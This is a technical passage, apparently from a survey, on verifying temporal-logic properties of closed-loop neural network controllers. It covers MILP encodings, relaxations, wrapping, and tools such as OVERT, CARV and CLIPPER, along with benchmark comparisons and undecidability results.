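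Operators can also nest. "Within 5 steps the vehicle enters the goal and then stays for 3 more" is an "or" over six entry times, each of which requires four consecutive steps in the goal. Its horizon is 5 + 3 = 8 steps, so the verifier must unroll eight copies of the loop. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule for computing the horizon. An atom has horizon 0, "and" and "or" take the larger of their parts' horizons, and a temporal operator with bound b adds b to the horizon of the formula inside it.

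### Searching for a violation

As with single outputs, the verifier negates the property and searches for a trajectory that satisfies the negation. Before searching, it pushes the "not" inwards to the atoms. This swaps "and" with "or" and "always" with "eventually", but leaves "next" unchanged. At each atom, the "not" reverses the inequality.

In their work on uncertain environments, Akintunde and colleagues write the property with strict inequalities so that its negation contains only non-strict ones, which solvers accept.

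A trajectory violates "always safe" if it is unsafe at a single step:

unsafe₀ or unsafe₁ or … or unsafeₖ

The verifier can write a separate program for each step t, with t copies of the loop and the constraint that xₜ is unsafe. It can solve the shortest programs first and stop at the first counterexample. Once it has proved that every trajectory is safe at the early steps, it can add their safety as a constraint in the later programs. This constraint excludes no real trajectory and may tighten the relaxation.

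To violate "eventually in the goal", a trajectory has to miss the goal at every step:

outside₀ and outside₁ and … and outsideₖ

These constraints all apply to the same trajectory, so they belong in one program with k copies of the loop. Separate programs for each step would not be enough, because their solutions could come from different starting states.

A trajectory violates "ψ until φ" if φ fails at every step up to k, or if ψ fails at some step j < k and φ has not held at any step up to and including j. Checking for violations takes k + 1 programs, one for each j and one for the case where φ never holds.

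Nested formulas can produce far more cases. Take "within m steps, φ becomes true and holds for n further steps". A violating trajectory must have a failure of φ in each of m + 1 overlapping windows of n + 1 steps. Choosing the failing step separately for each window gives (n + 1)ᵐ⁺¹ combinations, or ten billion when m and n are both 9. Binary variables keep the program small. Let δₛ = 1 force φ to fail at step s, and require

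δᵢ + δᵢ₊₁ + … + δᵢ₊ₙ ≥ 1 for every i from 0 to m

For m = n = 9 this takes 19 binary variables, one for each step. The solver may still have to search through many of their combinations.

### Goals with two sides

The shape of the regions also affects the constraints. Suppose an aircraft must stay out of the band −100 ≤ h ≤ 100. A violation is a state inside the band, so it satisfies both h ≥ −100 and h ≤ 100. Now suppose a vehicle must reach the interval |s| ≤ 0.5. A violation is a state outside the interval, which lies in one of two separate regions, s < −0.5 or s > 0.5.

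A binary variable can select the piece. If s ranges from −2 to 2, the constraints are

s ≥ 2.5δ − 2 and s ≤ 2.5δ − 0.5

With δ = 1 they require s ≥ 0.5, and with δ = 0 they require s ≤ −0.5. If δ can take any value from 0 to 1, they allow every s in the range. For example, δ = 0.5 allows s = 0, the centre of the goal. No convex relaxation of this constraint can exclude such values, because the smallest convex region that contains both pieces is the whole range from −2 to 2.

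If the state's range extends past both sides of the goal at every step, relaxing these choices has the same effect as deleting the goal from the program. Every real trajectory then satisfies the relaxed program, including those that go straight to the goal, so the LP cannot prove that the vehicle arrives.

The verifier therefore has to split each step into two cases, with the state to the left or right of the goal. Steps 0 to k give up to 2ᵏ⁺¹ combinations, or up to (2d)ᵏ⁺¹ for a box-shaped goal in d dimensions, which has 2d sides. Bounds on the state rule out many of these combinations. For example, if the state cannot be below −0.5 at some step, "outside" reduces to s ≥ 0.5 there, and that step needs no split.

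### The order of "every" and "some"

A system without a network can show a common mistake. The state s updates by s′ = s − 1, starts anywhere from 1 to 2, and should satisfy |s| ≤ 0.5 within two steps. The table gives the range of s at each step for all starting states and for each half of the starting interval.

| Step | Start from 1 to 2 | Start from 1 to 1.5 | Start from 1.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
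| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | −1 to 0 | −1 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 |

Every trajectory reaches the goal. Those that start at 1.5 or below are in it at step 1, and those that start at 1.5 or above are in it at step 2. But they are never all in the goal at the same step, so a verifier that compares each range in the second column with the goal cannot prove the property. It would be looking for one step that works for every start, although the property allows different steps for different starts. Splitting the starting region at 1.5 fixes this, because each half has a step at which its whole range lies inside the goal.

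The single program for the negation needs no split, because the ranges allow the state to miss the goal on only one side at each step. A violating trajectory must therefore have s₁ > 0.5 and s₂ < −0.5. These conditions require the starting state to satisfy both s₀ > 1.5 and s₀ < 1.5, which is a contradiction.

With non-strict inequalities, s₀ = 1.5 would be a false alarm, because its trajectory touches the edge of the goal at both steps. To avoid this, the verifier can maximise the margin m by which a trajectory stays outside the goal. The constraints become s₀ ≥ 1.5 + m and s₀ ≤ 1.5 − m, so m is at most 0 and no trajectory misses the goal. This works because s₀ appears in the constraints for both steps, whereas a list of ranges doesn't record that both steps depend on the same s₀.

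The example also refutes a lemma in the article by Hosseini and colleagues. They state, without proof, that if one can decide whether a system satisfies φ and whether it satisfies ψ, one can also decide "φ and ψ", "φ or ψ" and "not φ". A system satisfies a formula when all its trajectories do. The claim about "and" is correct, because all trajectories satisfy "φ and ψ" exactly when all satisfy φ and all satisfy ψ.

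For "or", let φ be "in the goal at step 1" and ψ be "in the goal at step 2". The system satisfies neither formula, yet it satisfies "φ or ψ". If the goal shrinks to |s| ≤ 0.4, the system still satisfies neither formula, but it also fails "φ or ψ", because the trajectory from 1.5 passes through 0.5 and −0.5. The separate verdicts are the same in both cases but the correct answers differ, so no rule can compute the answer for "φ or ψ" from the verdicts on φ and ψ.

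"Not" has the same problem. The system fails φ, and it also fails "not φ" because a start at 1.2 leads to 0.2, which is inside the goal. A system that stayed at s = 3 forever would also fail φ but would satisfy "not φ".

Hosseini and colleagues use the lemma to prove that verification of bounded formulas is decidable. The theorem still holds, because a verifier can encode the negation of the whole formula as one MILP. The gap matters more for their two algorithms, which they describe only for one inequality at one step, on the grounds that every bounded formula is a combination of these. Positive answers can be combined safely. For example, if every trajectory is in the goal at step 1, then "eventually" holds. But a tool that took "no" at every step as a refutation would wrongly reject the system above.

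### The formula as extra ReLU layers

Another approach avoids a special encoding by making the formula part of the network. It uses signal temporal logic, in which a formula is true or false on each trajectory and also has a numerical value, called its robustness. An atom μ(x) ≥ 0 has the value μ(x). "And" and "always" take the minimum of their parts' values, "or" and "eventually" take the maximum, and "until" uses both operations. If the atoms are non-strict and the formula contains no "not", it is true exactly when its robustness is at least 0. The size of the robustness measures the margin by which the trajectory satisfies or violates the formula.

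ReLUs can compute the maximum exactly, as in the earlier max(x, y) example, and the minimum in the same way:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

Hashemi and colleagues use a version with four ReLUs, which does not have to carry a past the layer separately. For the maximum it is

½[ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b) + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)]

and for the minimum the last two signs are negative. To find the maximum of many values, the layers compare them in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on. A thousand time steps take ten rounds, so the depth of these layers grows only with the logarithm of the horizon, although the early layers may be very wide. The formula fixes all the weights, so the layers need no training.

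When the environment is linear or a ReLU network, the unrolled loop is one deep network that can pass the whole trajectory to the formula's layers. The combined network takes x₀ and outputs the robustness, and the property holds if the output is at least 0 for every x₀ in the starting region. Any verifier for single networks can check this, and Hashemi and colleagues use an exact one.

The small example shows how a relaxation handles such layers. Step 0 is never in the goal, so we can ignore it. At steps 1 and 2 the values of the atom are

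a = 0.5 − |s₁| = 1.5 − s₀ and b = 0.5 − |s₂| = s₀ − 1.5

and the robustness is max(a, b) = |s₀ − 1.5|. Its true minimum is 0. The ReLU's input, b − a, ranges from −1 to 1. Linear bound propagation replaces the ReLU with a lower line of slope α, which gives

max(a, b) ≥ a + α(b − a) = (1 − 2α)(1.5 − s₀)

The minimum of the right-hand side over the starting states is −½|1 − 2α|. The CROWN rule sets α = 1, which gives a bound of −0.5 that is too loose to prove the property. Optimising the slope gives α = ½ and a bound of 0, which proves the property without splitting the starting region.

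Two-sided goals remain hard, however. The network computes |s| as ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), and if s ranges from −2 to 2, the triangles allow this sum to be 2 at every s. The relaxed value of 0.5 − |s| can then be −1.5 even at the centre of the goal. This is the same failure as with the relaxed binary variable, so the verifier still has to split.

In *RampoNN*, Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025) tried the approach on conventional control programs for a water tank and a car engine. Their tool groups trajectories by the branches the program takes and discards a group when the lower bound on its robustness is positive. When they used ReLU networks for both the environment and the formula and computed the bounds with α-CROWN, almost every group stayed undecided, and the search reached its three-hour limit without finding any violations. They then replaced the ReLUs with polynomials. These only approximate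 the minimum and maximum, but they gave much tighter bounds, and this version found more violations than any tool they compared it with.

The experiment does not show that the formula layers caused the undecided results. Tsujio and colleagues measured looseness only for the learned environments. For the water tank, the sets computed from ReLU networks had 4 to 220 times the volume of the sets found by sampling, compared with 1.9 to 2.7 times for the polynomial networks. State bounds that loose would have left most groups undecided no matter how the tool evaluated the formula.

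### Branching futures

In an uncertain environment, one starting state can lead to many trajectories, which form a tree. A requirement may apply to every path in the tree or to at least one. "On every path the aircraft stays safe" is a safety requirement, while "on some path the robot reaches the exit" only means that success is possible. Computation tree logic (CTL) has operators for both kinds of requirement.

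Akintunde and colleagues define a bounded temporal logic, because verification is undecidable without a time limit. The logic has two temporal operators, "on all paths, φ holds after k steps" and "on some path, φ holds after k steps", which can be nested. Each formula is true or false of a state, and the system satisfies a formula if it is true of every starting state.

The order of "every" and "some" matters even with a single starting state. One branch may reach the goal at step 1 and another at step 2, so "on all paths, within two steps" is weaker than "on all paths at step 1, or on all paths at step 2". The recursive definition of bounded "until" accounts for this. To reach a goal within k steps, it requires that either the current state is in the goal or every possible next state meets the same requirement with k − 1 steps.

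Suppose each state has b possible successors, each given by a piecewise linear function. To encode "some successor satisfies φ", the program uses b binary variables to select a successor and needs only one copy of the constraints for φ. Encoding "every successor satisfies φ" takes b copies of those constraints, one per successor, because they must all hold at once.

Negating the formula swaps the two operators, so checking that all paths are safe takes a smaller program than checking that some path succeeds. For the first, the verifier looks for one bad path, and the program grows in proportion to k × b, where k is the number of steps and b is the number of successors per state. The second requires looking for a starting state from which every path fails, so the program grows roughly as bᵏ. With three successors and six steps, the first program encodes 18 transitions and the second 1,092.

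Akintunde and colleagues prove matching differences in complexity. Bounded safety is coNP-complete because every violation has a short certificate, made up of a starting state and a path, and finding one is as hard as verifying a single network. The full bounded logic is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. The proof uses logic problems that alternate "for every" and "there is", and nested path operators can express this alternation. Their upper bound for the full logic is coNEXPTIME, which allows certificates of exponential length, because the MILP can be exponentially large.

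As with single networks, the verifier can encode an "or" in one large MILP or solve a separate, smaller MILP for each alternative. It can solve the separate MILPs in parallel, and a solution to any one of them refutes the property.

Akintunde and colleagues compared the two on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. The pilot may respond to an advisory with any of three accelerations. At the start, the other aircraft is 129 to 133 feet below and the pilot is descending towards it. The property is that on all paths the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart vertically after exactly k seconds.

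The table gives the times in seconds for an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, for which the property holds at all six steps. The parallel runs used eight processes, and the time limit was two hours.

| Steps | Separate MILPs | In parallel | One after another | One large MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 27 | 10.7 | 26.1 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 81 | 39.6 | 109.9 | over 7,200 |
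| 5 | 243 | 145.6 | 433.5 | over 7,200 |
| 6 | 729 | 797.4 | 2,174 | over 7,200 |

Separate MILPs helped even more when the property was false. With a descent of 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft could come too close at four of the six steps. Solving the MILPs one after another found each violation within 2.3 seconds, because the first MILP already had a solution. The single large MILP took 751 seconds to find the last of the four.

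The solutions also show what went wrong. In one trajectory, with a descent of 22.5 feet per second, the system advised the pilot to climb at every step. By the third second the aircraft was climbing, but only 97.7 feet from the other aircraft.

The proofs assume that the pilot always chooses one of the three accelerations. The original model allows any value in a continuous interval, and an intermediate value could lead to a different sequence of advisories.

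### Several agents

When several agents act at once, a requirement can concern what one of them can achieve. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues add a bounded operator meaning "this group can bring about φ after k steps, whatever the others do". The group's choice becomes an "or" and the others' responses become an "and", so the encoding and the complexity bounds resemble those for bounded CTL. They tested it on two aircraft, each with its own VerticalCAS and a choice of two accelerations per step, checking whether one pilot can always reach a safe separation after k seconds. This time neither encoding was consistently faster. When the other aircraft started 50 or 90 feet above, one large MILP answered the five-step question in under ten seconds, while separate MILPs exceeded the one-hour limit at three steps. When it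 started 30 feet below, separate MILPs solved one after another answered the three-step question in 59 seconds, compared with 303 seconds for the large one. Neither encoding could answer the four-step question from that starting position.

Hosseini and colleagues tested nested formulas on teams of two and four agents that should cover an equal number of landmarks. The agents' networks have memory, which the verifier also unrolls. The first formula requires the first agent to reach a landmark within t steps and stay at a landmark for t more. The second requires that, from each of the first t steps, the agent is at a landmark again within t steps. For t up to 9, they found that the running time grew almost exponentially with t. They report that the first formula holds and the second fails, which is impossible for t ≥ 1. Both formulas refer to windows of equal length that all share one step.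 An agent that stays at a landmark throughout one window is there at the shared step, so it visits a landmark in every window. The article's text describes the two properties in the opposite order to its formulas, so the labels were probably swapped. The results would then mean that the agent always visits a landmark in every window but does not always stay at a landmark throughout one.

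## How looseness grows over time and how it is limited

To check a temporal formula, a verifier needs to know where the state can be at each step. Solving an exact program soon becomes too slow as the number of steps grows, so verifiers bound the state with relaxations, as they do for single networks. They compute each step's bounds from the previous step's bounds, so looseness carries forward and can grow.

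### Two ways to lose information

Suppose a controller applies the force u = −ReLU(s), so that the state changes to

s′ = s − ReLU(s)

and suppose s starts between −1 and 1. Positive states move to 0 and the others stay put. After one step the state is between −1 and 0, and it never moves again.

A verifier that bounds the control separately finds that u lies between −1 and 0. It then adds the ranges of s and u, which gives −2 ≤ s′ ≤ 1. To reach −2, the controller would have to apply full force at s = −1, where it applies none. Repeating the calculation from this range gives [−3, 1], and the lower bound falls by 1 at every step.

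An LP avoids this by keeping the state and the control linked. Write a for the ReLU's output. The triangle's lower side a ≥ s gives s′ = s − a ≤ 0, and its sloping side gives

s′ ≥ s − (s + 1)/2 = (s − 1)/2 ≥ −1

This is the true range, [−1, 0]. The neuron is inactive from then on, so the later steps are exact too.

Information can also disappear between steps. Take a system with two state variables and no network,

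(p, q) → ((p + q)/2, (p − q)/2)

with p and q between −1 and 1. Two steps turn (p, q) into (p/2, q/2), so the set of reachable states halves in width every two steps. After 20 steps both variables are within 1/1024 of zero.

One step turns the starting square into a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). The smallest box around this diamond is the original square, so a verifier that stores only a range for each variable gets [−1, 1] for both at every step. Its arithmetic is exact, but the box omits the constraint that p and q cannot both be 1. Control engineers call this loss of precision the wrapping effect. Writing the later state in terms of the starting state, as p₂ = p₀/2, avoids it.

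Wrapping occurs only when there are at least two state variables. With one state variable, later steps depend on earlier ones through a single number, and an interval describes any convex set of numbers exactly. So solving one LP per step gives the same bounds on the final state as solving one LP for the whole horizon, if both use the same neuron bounds.

### One step at a time, all steps at once, or a mixture

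The simplest way to cover a long horizon is to compute a box that contains every state reachable in one step, then repeat from that box. Each calculation involves one copy of the network, so the total time grows linearly with the number of steps. Reach-LP, which Everett and colleagues introduced in 2021, works this way. It bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the state, substitutes them into the environment's equations, and solves a small LP for each bound on the next state. This keeps the state and the control linked within a step, but each new step starts from a region that contains states the real loop cannot reach.

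Whole-horizon analysis instead bounds the state at step t directly from the starting region, through t copies of the network. This avoids wrapping, but the amount of computation grows quickly. Bounding the state at each of 52 steps involves 1 + 2 + … + 52 = 1,378 copies of the network, compared with 52 for step-by-step analysis.

Sidrane and colleagues combine the two in OVERT. Their hybrid computes one-step boxes at most steps. At chosen steps, it computes a tighter box by analysing all the steps since the last tight box together. They tested it on a pendulum that starts about 60 degrees from the vertical and must not swing past −0.2167 radians (12 degrees on the other side) within 25 steps. The one-step boxes were too loose to prove this, but the hybrid proved it with tight boxes at steps 10, 20 and 25. On the larger of two controllers, with two layers of 50 ReLUs, the hybrid took just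 under 12 minutes, while the one-step boxes took less than four.

The one-step method failed mainly because it replaced the reachable set with a box 25 times. Triangle relaxations of the ReLUs did not cause the failure, since OVERT encodes the ReLUs exactly with binary variables.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* measured both kinds of loss on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. The verifier divides the states into a 128 × 128 grid and, after each calculation, marks every cell the aircraft might be in. All the methods showed that the aircraft settles near the centre line, but some gave tighter bounds than others. Bounding the steering separately from the state left 661 cells marked. Linking the two, and describing the result more precisely than with a box, left 383. Analysing two steps together left 240, but raised the computing time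 from 51 hours to 3,955.

Linking can also fail when the initial bounds are too loose. The steering equation contains a tangent, which is infinite at 90 degrees. When the researchers added the equation to the network as an extra layer, α,β-CROWN's first bounds on the angle were loose enough to include 90 degrees, so the bound on the next state became infinite. They had to analyze the network exactly instead.

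### Refining a box only when it matters

A loose box does no harm if it stays clear of everything dangerous. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, base their method, CARV, on this observation. CARV computes one-step boxes until one of them overlaps an unsafe region. It then tries to replace that box with a tighter one:

1. It looks back through the last k steps for a box that it has already tightened, and analyses all the steps from there to the present together.
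2. If the new box still overlaps the unsafe region, it tries an earlier tightened box.
3. If none of these works, it returns to the starting region and computes a chain of tight boxes in strides of up to k steps.

If the overlap remains, CARV stops without a proof.

Rober and How compared CARV with three other methods on two tasks. In one, a controller pushes a point mass along a line for 30 steps. In the other, a network with layers of 40, 20 and 10 ReLUs steers a robot past two round obstacles for 52 steps. Partitioning cuts the starting region into small boxes and follows each one step by step. The hybrid method computes a tight box on a fixed schedule (every 10 steps for the robot).

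| Method | Point mass | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | 20.8 s | 540 s |
| Whole horizon | 29.4 s | out of memory |
| Hybrid with a fixed schedule | 1.8 s, no proof | 9.7 s, no proof |
| CARV | 3.1 s | 9.3 s |

One figure caption gives CARV's time on the robot as 13 seconds. Partitioning needed 6 × 6 × 18 = 648 starting boxes and so 33,696 one-step calculations, which used all 32 GB of the computer's memory. Rober and How found this partition by trial and error. The whole-horizon method finished 40 of the 52 steps before running out of memory after 390 seconds. Up to then, its boxes were about as tight as those from partitioning.

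CARV and the hybrid took almost the same time on the robot, but the hybrid used its computation on the wrong steps, and two of its boxes near the end overlapped an obstacle. CARV computed only one-step boxes up to step 35, when a box first touched the second obstacle, and then went back to tighten the chain.

The choice of k mattered much less for CARV than for the hybrid. With k below 8, neither method could prove the robot safe, and at k = 8 both could. For every larger value tested, up to 24, CARV succeeded and the hybrid failed, presumably because a longer stride leaves more loose boxes between the tight ones.

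Rober and How then enlarged the obstacles, whose radii were 2.2 and 1.6, to test each method with less room for looseness. The hybrid already failed when both radii grew by 0.002. Partitioning, with the same 648 boxes, worked up to an increase of 0.11. CARV worked up to 0.20 with k = 10 and 0.29 with k = 24. No method that uses upright boxes could have worked beyond 0.33, so CARV came close to the limit for such boxes.

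### Joining steps for a controller that sees images

The braking study from the section on unrolling shows how bad wrapping can be when each step is short. The researchers divide the car's possible distances (0 to 60 metres) and speeds (0 to 30 metres per second) into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. The method rounds each result outwards to whole cells.

In the cell with the greatest distance and the lowest speed, the car is about 60 metres from the obstacle and moves at no more than 0.3 metres per second, so it covers at most 1.5 centimetres in one control period of 0.05 seconds. But a car at the near edge of its cell crosses into the next one, and the method must then allow for a car anywhere in that cell, including at its near edge. In the analysis, the car can therefore get 60 centimetres closer at each step. It can reach the last cell before the obstacle after 99 steps, or about five seconds,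 while a real car at that speed would need more than three minutes.

Analysing several steps together means rounding less often. The table gives the number of cells proved safe for the convolutional controller at three control rates. Simulations found a crash from each cell counted in the second column, so no method could prove those cells safe.

| Decisions per second | Crash found | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Undecided after three |
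|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |

A controller that makes fewer decisions per second drives slightly worse but is much easier to verify, because the car moves further between roundings. The study's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 decisions per second.

With the controller making ten decisions per second, analyzing three steps together tripled the computing time. For a larger, transformer-based controller, the number of safe cells rose from 390 to 5,707, while the time rose only from 2,631 to 3,609 GPU-hours. A sound three-step analysis must also check the states after the first and second steps, since the car could crash before the third.

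### Enclosing nonlinear dynamics

An LP or a MILP cannot contain a sine or a product of two variables. OVERT encloses each such function between piecewise-linear lower and upper bounds, whereas Akintunde and colleagues trained networks to approximate these functions.

OVERT first breaks an equation into simple parts so that each nonlinear part has a single input. For sin(x² + y − log z), it introduces new variables for x² and log z, combines them with y in a linear equation, and takes the sine of the result. It rewrites products using the identity xy = exp(log x + log y), which holds for positive numbers, after shifting and rescaling the variables so that the logarithms exist.

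OVERT then divides each function's range into intervals where the function curves only one way. Where a curve bends downwards, as the sine does between 0 and π, any chord lies below it and any tangent above it. Where it bends upwards, chords lie above it and tangents below. OVERT chooses the points where the bound's linear pieces meet to minimise the area between the bound and the curve. For sin θ with θ between 0 and 1, a single chord lies up to 0.060 below the curve, while two chords that meet at θ = 0.5 lie at most 0.021 below it.

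Minimum and maximum operations can express these bounds, so the solver handles them with binary variables, much as it handles ReLUs. OVERT also moves each bound slightly away from the curve to guard against rounding errors. Each extra piece adds binary variables, but Sidrane and colleagues found that the network's binary variables slowed the solver far more. They could therefore use enough pieces to keep the relative error below 2%.

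If the resulting program has no solution, the original equations have no counterexample either, at least in discrete time. A solution, however, may be a false alarm. OVERT needs a range for each variable before it can draw the chords for the enclosures, so it computes one-step boxes even when the goal is only to check whether the whole-horizon program has a solution. If those boxes are loose, the chords span a wider range and fit the curve less well.

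For the pendulum with the smaller controller, checking only whether a violation exists took 77 seconds for 25 steps, while computing the tight boxes took 99 seconds. dReal, a general solver for nonlinear constraints, had not finished after 12 hours.

OvertPoly, a later tool, can enclose a function of several variables without breaking it up. As *Closing the Loop* explains, it places a grid over the function's inputs and stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point. It then cuts the grid cells into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and interpolates linearly across each one. OvertPoly still passes the whole problem to a MILP solver, so it cannot handle large networks. Its encoding also requires ReLU controllers.

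### CLIPPER

*Closing the Loop* (September 2026) replaces the MILP solver with bound propagation and case splitting on a GPU. Its algorithm, CLIPPER, starts from OvertPoly's enclosures and has four stages.

**Relaxed enclosures.** Bound propagation needs one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each function over a whole box, but the enclosures consist of many pieces. CLIPPER picks any slope c for the lower bound and then raises the line until it touches the lowest of the stored values. In symbols, if L(p) is the lower value at grid point p, the bound is

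c·x + b, where b is the smallest value of L(p) − c·p over the grid

In the sin θ example, the lower values are 0, 0.479 and 0.841 at θ = 0, 0.5 and 1. A slope of 0.8 gives the bound 0.8θ, and a slope of 0.9 gives 0.9θ − 0.059. Every slope gives a sound bound, because a line below the enclosure at all the grid points is also below it between them. CLIPPER can therefore tune the slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does.

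CLIPPER first computes one-step boxes over the horizon, which fix the range that each relaxation has to cover. If these boxes prove the property, it stops. If a box fails the check, CLIPPER runs a backward pass from that step to the start, through the controllers and the dynamics together. This gives a bound that is linear in the starting state and any disturbances, and wrapping loosens it much less than it loosens the boxes.

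If the bound is still too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem into cases, as verifiers do for single networks. It can split a neuron, the starting region, or the range of a state variable at a later step. For example, the relaxation of the cosine of a car's heading may be loosest at step 15. Halving the starting region may barely narrow the heading's range at that step, so CLIPPER can split that range directly. It then recomputes the boxes for the steps after that separately for each half.

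To choose where to split, CLIPPER computes the gradient of the final bound with respect to each state variable and neuron in a backward pass. It then splits where the gradient is largest.

The developers tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural controllers, after converting them to discrete time. They report that it "solved" ten. CLIPPER proved the property in six of these. In the other four, simulated trajectories violate the property, and "solved" means only that CLIPPER finished computing the reachable sets. The remaining two problems, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft, have true properties, but no tool solved them.

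CORA, the strongest competing tool, solved eight problems by the same definition and proved five properties. The table gives times in seconds for the six properties that CLIPPER proved. OVERTVerify is the verifier that Sidrane and colleagues built on OVERT.

| Problem | Steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 0.5 | 12 | 111 | 60.4 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 20 | 0.7 | 562 | 984 | 2.0 |
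| Car driving to a goal | 50 | 79.1 | 3,941 | 16,348 | 13.3 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 30 | 3.5 | unsupported | unsupported | no proof |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 30 | 865.1 | unsupported | unsupported | 265.1 |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 30 | 105.5 | unsupported | unsupported | 7.4 |

CLIPPER was much faster than the two MILP tools on every problem they support. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the car and both navigation problems, and it had the smallest final set on six of the 12 problems, compared with two for CLIPPER. This is probably because CORA uses zonotopes, which can tilt, while CLIPPER stores upright boxes. When a vehicle turns, its set of possible positions turns too, and an upright box has to grow to contain it, an effect called wrapping. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more, which takes time. But CORA failed on the attitude problem and on a 12-variable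 aeroplane, both of which CLIPPER handled within 15 seconds.

Two further experiments each tested one part of the design. In one, CLIPPER's relaxation was faster but looser than breaking each product into simple functions and relaxing those separately. After 15 steps of the car problem, the alternative gave a set with less than a third of the volume, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. Because the state has four variables, this reduction in volume makes each side of the box about a quarter shorter.

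The other experiment compared splitting later states with splitting only the starting region, with 96 cases allowed. Splitting later states reduced the final volume by a factor of 1.4 for the car and 1.7 for the rigid body, and took 15% to 25% longer. Each side of the box was only about 8% shorter.

CLIPPER never selected a neuron to split in any of these problems. The car's controller has 500 ReLUs, but only seven were unstable in the first pass, so nearly all the looseness came from the dynamics. These results therefore provide little evidence of how well CLIPPER would perform on a large controller.

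The developers ran CLIPPER on the 3,868 undecided cells of the braking controller that acts 20 times a second, and proved 1,116 of them safe. A simple calculation that ignores the network is enough to prove 1,105 of these safe, because the car loses a little speed at every step even if it never brakes, and from those cells it would still stop in time. Bounding the network settled at most 11 more, and 2,752 cells are still undecided.

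### Using loose bounds to shrink an exact program

Loose bounds can also speed up an exact method. Hosseini and colleagues first push boxes through the loop one step at a time, which they call bound propagation through time. If this fails to prove the property, they build a MILP for all the steps. They use the boxes to identify which neurons are stable at each step, since those neurons need no binary variable.

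Their networks have memory because each one passes a vector of hidden values to itself at the next step. To unroll such a network, the verifier creates a feedforward copy for each step and feeds the hidden values from each copy into the next.

A small example from their article shows why the exact program is still necessary. At each step a network receives two new inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and updates a stored value z, which starts at 0:

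z′ = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z)

The second inner ReLU is always at least as large as the first, so z stays at 0. Interval analysis bounds the two separately, so its upper bound on z grows by 1 per step. This is enough to prove that z ≤ 2 after two steps but not after three. An LP with triangle relaxations links the two ReLUs through their shared inputs, which slows the bound's growth to ½ per step. The MILP gives a bound of 0 at every step. It also needs no binary variable for ReLU(x₁ + x₂), because the intervals show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative.

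Hosseini and colleagues tested the combination on a simulated lunar lander whose controller has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. They asked whether the lander's tilt is below a given angle after t steps, for three angles and t from 1 to 10. The table shows the range of times in seconds over the three angles. The earlier method turns the recurrent network into one large feedforward network, and the recursive MILP adds each step's constraints to those of the previous step.

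| Steps | Earlier method | Recursive MILP | Recursive MILP with propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 to 25 | 5.8 to 6.7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414 to 440 | 26 to 29 | 0.2 to 14.5 |
| 5 | 7,972 to 8,649 | 78 to 84 | 50 to 56 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 336 to 394 | 193 to 287 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392 to 2,241 | 396 to 553 |

Propagation alone settled seven of the 30 questions (all three at step 1, all three at step 2 and one at step 3), each in 0.2 seconds or less. From step 4 onwards the boxes were too loose to prove anything, but they still removed enough binary variables to help the solver. At ten steps the combination was 3.5 to 4 times as fast as the recursive MILP alone. The article describes this speedup as around an order of magnitude, but its table does not support that figure.

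Hosseini and colleagues approximate the trigonometric functions in the lander's equations with piecewise linear ones instead of bounding them above and below, as OVERT does. Their MILP is exact for the approximated equations, so its results may not hold for the simulated lander.

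## Properties with no time limit

The proofs so far cover only a finite number of steps. A lander whose tilt stays within bounds for ten steps may still tip over on the eleventh. "Always" and "eventually", in their ordinary sense, have no final step, so a verifier cannot decide properties that use them by unrolling the loop to the end.

### Why no method always works

No algorithm can decide, for every closed loop with a ReLU network, whether some trajectory ever reaches a given region. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this by making the loop run a computer program.

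The programs have a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter that isn't 0, jump to another line if a counter is 0, or stop. Such programs can imitate any computer, so no algorithm can tell for every such program whether it will stop.

The state of the loop consists of the current line number p and the counters c and d. Each run of the network carries out one instruction. To detect whether the program is at line ℓ, the network can compute

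a = ReLU(ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2 ReLU(p − ℓ))

which is 1 when p = ℓ and 0 for every other whole number. "Add 1 to c" at line ℓ then becomes c + a, and "subtract 1" becomes ReLU(c − a). For a jump, ReLU(a − c) is 1 only if the program is at line ℓ and c is 0, so the network adds a fixed multiple of this value to the line number. The environment simply returns the network's output as the next state. The loop reaches the line with the "stop" instruction exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm for reachability would also decide whether programs stop.

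Reachability with no time limit is undecidable even for a network with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, starting from a single state. Akintunde and colleagues had also stated that reachability is undecidable in their work on uncertain environments.

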